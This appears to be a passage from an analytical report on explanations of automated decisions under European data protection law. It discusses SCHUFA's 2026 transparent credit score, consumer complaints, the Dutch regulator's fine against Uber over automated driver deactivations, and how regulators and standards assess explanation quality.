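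A reply can also leave out a whole category of data, which the recipient cannot discover by checking the copy for mistakes. Stegmüller reports in *SCHUFA* that the German credit agency SCHUFA keeps historical payment data for testing its newest score but leaves it out of the copy that people receive on request. The digital rights organisation noyb accuses the agency of running a "shadow database" and has announced a lawsuit. SCHUFA rejects the accusation.

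### A credit score that people can add up

SCHUFA introduced a new credit score on 17 March 2026, after the CJEU had ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA calls it "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". The score ranges from 100 to 999 and is the sum of the points for twelve criteria. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, puts the number of criteria in the previous score at about 100, while Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, counts some 250 data attributes.

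The criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card, recent credit inquiries and any payment problems. Huertas gives the points for payment problems:

| Payment record | Points |
|---|---|
| No payment problems | 264 |
| Problem just resolved | 100 |
| Resolved one year ago | 135 |
| Resolved two years ago | 152 |

SCHUFA calculates no score while a problem is unresolved. With this table, a woman who finds someone else's newly settled debt in her file can work out that it lowered her score by 264 − 100 = 164 points. After two years it would still lower her score by 112 points. She can do this without SHAP or an expert, and she can look up her data and score in a free account. On this point the new score is an improvement on D&B's "equal weighting", which CK could not use to calculate anything.

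The table explains her score, but not a lender's refusal. SCHUFA acknowledges that banks combine the score with other data, and its explanation does not include the minimum score each lender requires. She can therefore prove that the error lowered her score by 164 points, but not that it was the reason she was refused the loan.

Her lender may not have used the new score either. SCHUFA says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that only about 25% of the companies that bought its earlier industry scores were using the new one, including eight of its 100 largest customers. It expected about 50% of these companies, including 25 of the 100 largest customers, to be using the new score by the end of 2026, and has given companies until the end of 2028 to switch. The share of credit decisions based on the new score could be higher or lower than the share of companies using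 it, since a large bank checks far more people than a small shop.

If an applicant was refused on an older score but receives an explanation of a newer one, she has the wrong explanation even if she can correctly reproduce all twelve of her new subtotals. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling entitles her to an explanation of the procedure actually applied to her. A company that reports on its explanations therefore needs to count the decisions in which the explained score was also the one used.

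Consumers do not see all of SCHUFA's scores. In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that SCHUFA still runs other models alongside the new score, including one for mortgages. Some of these are more complex, according to Hesse. ntv's *Bericht* (2026) describes consumer advocates as disappointed. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that SCHUFA rejected the criticism, though companies can get additional creditworthiness data on request. SCHUFA's statement that individuals and companies see the same score may be true of the new score, but it does not cover everything a lender can buy.

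### What consumers complained about

The most detailed criticism comes from the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), which analysed cases that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) quotes people whose rating dropped when SCHUFA introduced its new score, although their finances had not changed. Some asked SCHUFA why and received only a general description of the method. One man wrote in early April to ask for information and a correction, and had received no reply by 3 May. Another wanted to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address, but SCHUFA would accept only an official certificate that he had to pay for.

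These people wanted to know why they were rated lower under the new score than under the old one. The list of twelve criteria is not enough to explain that; they would have needed both calculations. An explanation can accurately describe the current model and still not explain a change that came from replacing the previous one.

Other complaints came from people who knew the criteria and thought them unreasonable. One objected to losing points for switching to cheaper providers, another asked what his flat had to do with his finances, and a 22-year-old man pointed out that he could hardly have a long credit history. Vzbv presents these cases as evidence of both poor traceability and unfairness, but they are better evidence of unfairness, since these consumers could name a criterion and argue against it. No one at SCHUFA had a reason to respond to them, because a criterion that works as designed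 is not an error in the consumer's data.

In one complaint, a man with more than EUR 300,000 in liquid funds and no debts felt harmed by his score of 695. He seems to have misunderstood the score, since neither savings nor a high income raises a SCHUFA score. *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a survey by the comparison site Verivox in which many people believed otherwise. Only about one respondent in ten had a mostly correct idea of how SCHUFA assesses creditworthiness, and on average respondents got more than half of the statements wrong. The article appeared on 18 March, the day after the launch, so the survey is a useful baseline but cannot show whether the new score has helped. To find out, someone would have to put the same statements to people who have since opened the free account.

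The cases also cannot show how common these problems are. Advice centres select them because they are striking, and vzbv warns in a footnote against drawing conclusions about frequency. According to SCHUFA's own figures, reported by Huertas, 83% of consumers stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down. If the same shares hold for the roughly 68 million people in its files, about 5.4 million moved down. Even if the score worked exactly as described, a small fraction of them could bring a large number of complaints to advice centres.

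German law has since become stricter. From 20 November 2026, SCHUFA must disclose what influences its score the most (Schaaf, 2026, *Schufa*). In a submission on scoring rules, vzbv had asked for disclosure of the strength and direction of each feature's influence. It also wanted companies to tell people they refuse which score they used, who calculated it and what part it played in the refusal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's scoring in October. The rulings concern the older model and received little attention, but Beata Hubrig argues in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) that they still matter because they set a dangerous course for the future.

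### Uber's deactivated drivers

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber EUR 824,990,000. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the case, which concerns events between 2018 and 2022. The AP found that Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts without human involvement, which cut off their income from the platform. It also found that Uber had not sufficiently informed drivers about automated decisions. According to the summary, Uber has stopped the violations and has appealed. No court has given a final ruling.

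The software temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken detours to raise the fare. Low customer ratings could lead to temporary or permanent deactivation. The French data protection authority (CNIL) confirms in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the AP treated all of these as automated decisions.

Uber disputed the facts, telling Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). That figure covers only one year and one reason, and excludes drivers suspended for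 suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total, so nobody outside the case can calculate what share of deactivated drivers received an explanation.

The investigation began with French drivers who wanted their data. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group, helped them request information about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. In 2020, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, took a collective complaint to the CNIL, which passed it to the AP because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In all, 171 drivers complained. Their complaints had already led to two fines. The first, of EUR 10 million in 2023, was partly for making access to personal data unnecessarily complicated, as Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* reports. The second, of EUR 290 million in 2024, was for transferring drivers' data to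 the United States.

The fine is weaker evidence about explanations than its size suggests. The EDPB's summary cites Articles 22 and 13 of the GDPR. Article 13 covers the notice that drivers should have received when Uber collected their data, so the decision does not establish what a good explanation of one driver's deactivation would have contained. The amount also cannot measure how poor the information was. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) points out that the published decision does not divide the fine between the two findings. The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, and it comes to about 1.85% of that turnover.

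Other recent cases also concern whether a company was allowed to automate a decision at all. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar firm that ran automatic credit checks before visiting customers. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, which is a closer precedent for the duty to explain. PPC Land mentions both cases.

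### Which cases reach a regulator

Complaints are a poor sample of explanations because they tend to reveal missing or useless ones and miss convincing false ones. To complain, people have to know that software made a decision about them and that they have rights, and many do not. In a survey that the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware that they could ask for human intervention, according to PPC Land. People who receive a clear but false explanation are also unlikely to complain, because they have no reason to doubt it.

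Enforcement cases are also easier to pursue with help. Even with two organisations supporting them, the Uber drivers waited six years from their complaint to the fine. By the time a decision is made, the company may have replaced the system, as SCHUFA did with its score, so enforcement cases often describe explanations that people no longer receive.

PPC Land reports that Dutch authorities imposed a fine in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, and that companies have overturned or are challenging close to 40% of the EUR 7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced across Europe. Because fines are so rare, a year without one for poor explanations is not evidence that explanations were good.

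Regulators can avoid some of these problems by choosing whom to examine. The DPC advises companies on AI products before launch, and its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes five years of this work. The DPC makes observations on six subjects, including transparency, the legal basis for processing and children's data. AI accounted for a quarter of the DPC's contact with controllers in May 2026, and generative AI for 79% of that AI-related contact, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. These discussions therefore concern chatbots more often than credit refusals. They are also voluntary and take place before any affected person has received an explanation, so even a precise count of the transparency problems raised in them would not be an error rate for systems in use.

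After the DPC raised concerns about transparency and retention periods in a chatbot from the online marketplace Etsy, the company added a link to its help centre and a statement on retention, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. Both changes raise disclosure coverage, but neither is evidence that users understood more.

In March 2026 the EDPB announced a broader, coordinated action in which 25 authorities examine whether controllers meet their duties to inform people. According to the EDPB's *CEF 2026* (2026), the authorities may open enforcement cases or only collect facts, and they planned to compare findings in the second half of the year. The joint report will probably appear in 2027, since the EDPB published its report on the 2025 action, about the right to erasure, in 2026. It could give a much better picture than complaints do, provided it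 states how each authority chose its controllers. Brandenburg's authority, for example, is concentrating on recruitment agencies, whose notices may differ from those of banks.

The EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment, including those by AI tools that screen candidates, as the topic of its 2027 action. The action will cover the right not to be subject to such decisions and the related right of access, so it is closer to individual explanations than the 2026 action, which concerns information in general. Authorities can compel an employer to show them the system, so they could sample rejected candidates, compare the reasons given with what the software did, and ask the candidates what they understood. The announcement does not say that they will, and each authority can choose whether to take part.

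### Whether anyone asks for a figure

None of these decisions or programmes sets a minimum for coverage or comprehension, or records that an authority accepted a coverage or comprehension figure as proof of compliance. The AP faulted Uber for not informing drivers sufficiently, but the published summaries do not give a percentage that would have been sufficient. According to PPC Land, the AP's 31-page draft guidance of April 2026 on the right to an explanation covers how general and specific explanations differ and how far trade secrets can limit them.

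US supervisors have come closer to requiring a test. In January 2025, the CFPB reported on examinations of credit card lenders that used complex scoring models. Its examiners directed lenders to test and validate how they chose the principal reasons in their refusal notices. This requires evidence that the stated reasons reflect how the model reached its decision, which goes further than checking a notice against a list of permitted reasons. However, lenders set their own pass mark, and the testing does not involve asking applicants what the notice meant to them. Examination reports also leave out the lenders' names, so applicants cannot find out whether their own notices came from a method the examiners questioned.

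ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that two international standards bodies published in 2025, describes approaches to making AI systems explainable and relates them to the aims of different groups, including developers, regulators and end users. It helps an organisation choose and document a method, but it does not set a minimum share of decisions, questions or readers that an explanation must cover.

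The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that support the AI Act. Its request covers the duties of those who make high-risk systems, including the duty to give clear information to the organisations that use them. It does not cover an affected person's right to an explanation under Article 86. A lender could therefore buy a scoring system that met all these standards and still have no agreed measure for the explanations in its own letters to applicants.

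In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose a different solution for credit scoring, in which a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies would produce the explanation reports. They observe that companies have a reason to reveal little, because information given to one customer is unlikely to stay confidential for long. An intermediary could examine the model without publishing it. It would also see many people's cases at once, as the citizens who pooled their access requests did, and could notice if two applicants with the same data had received different reasons. It would need the power to demand the model the lender really used, because a company would find it easiest to hand over one it had already made transparent.
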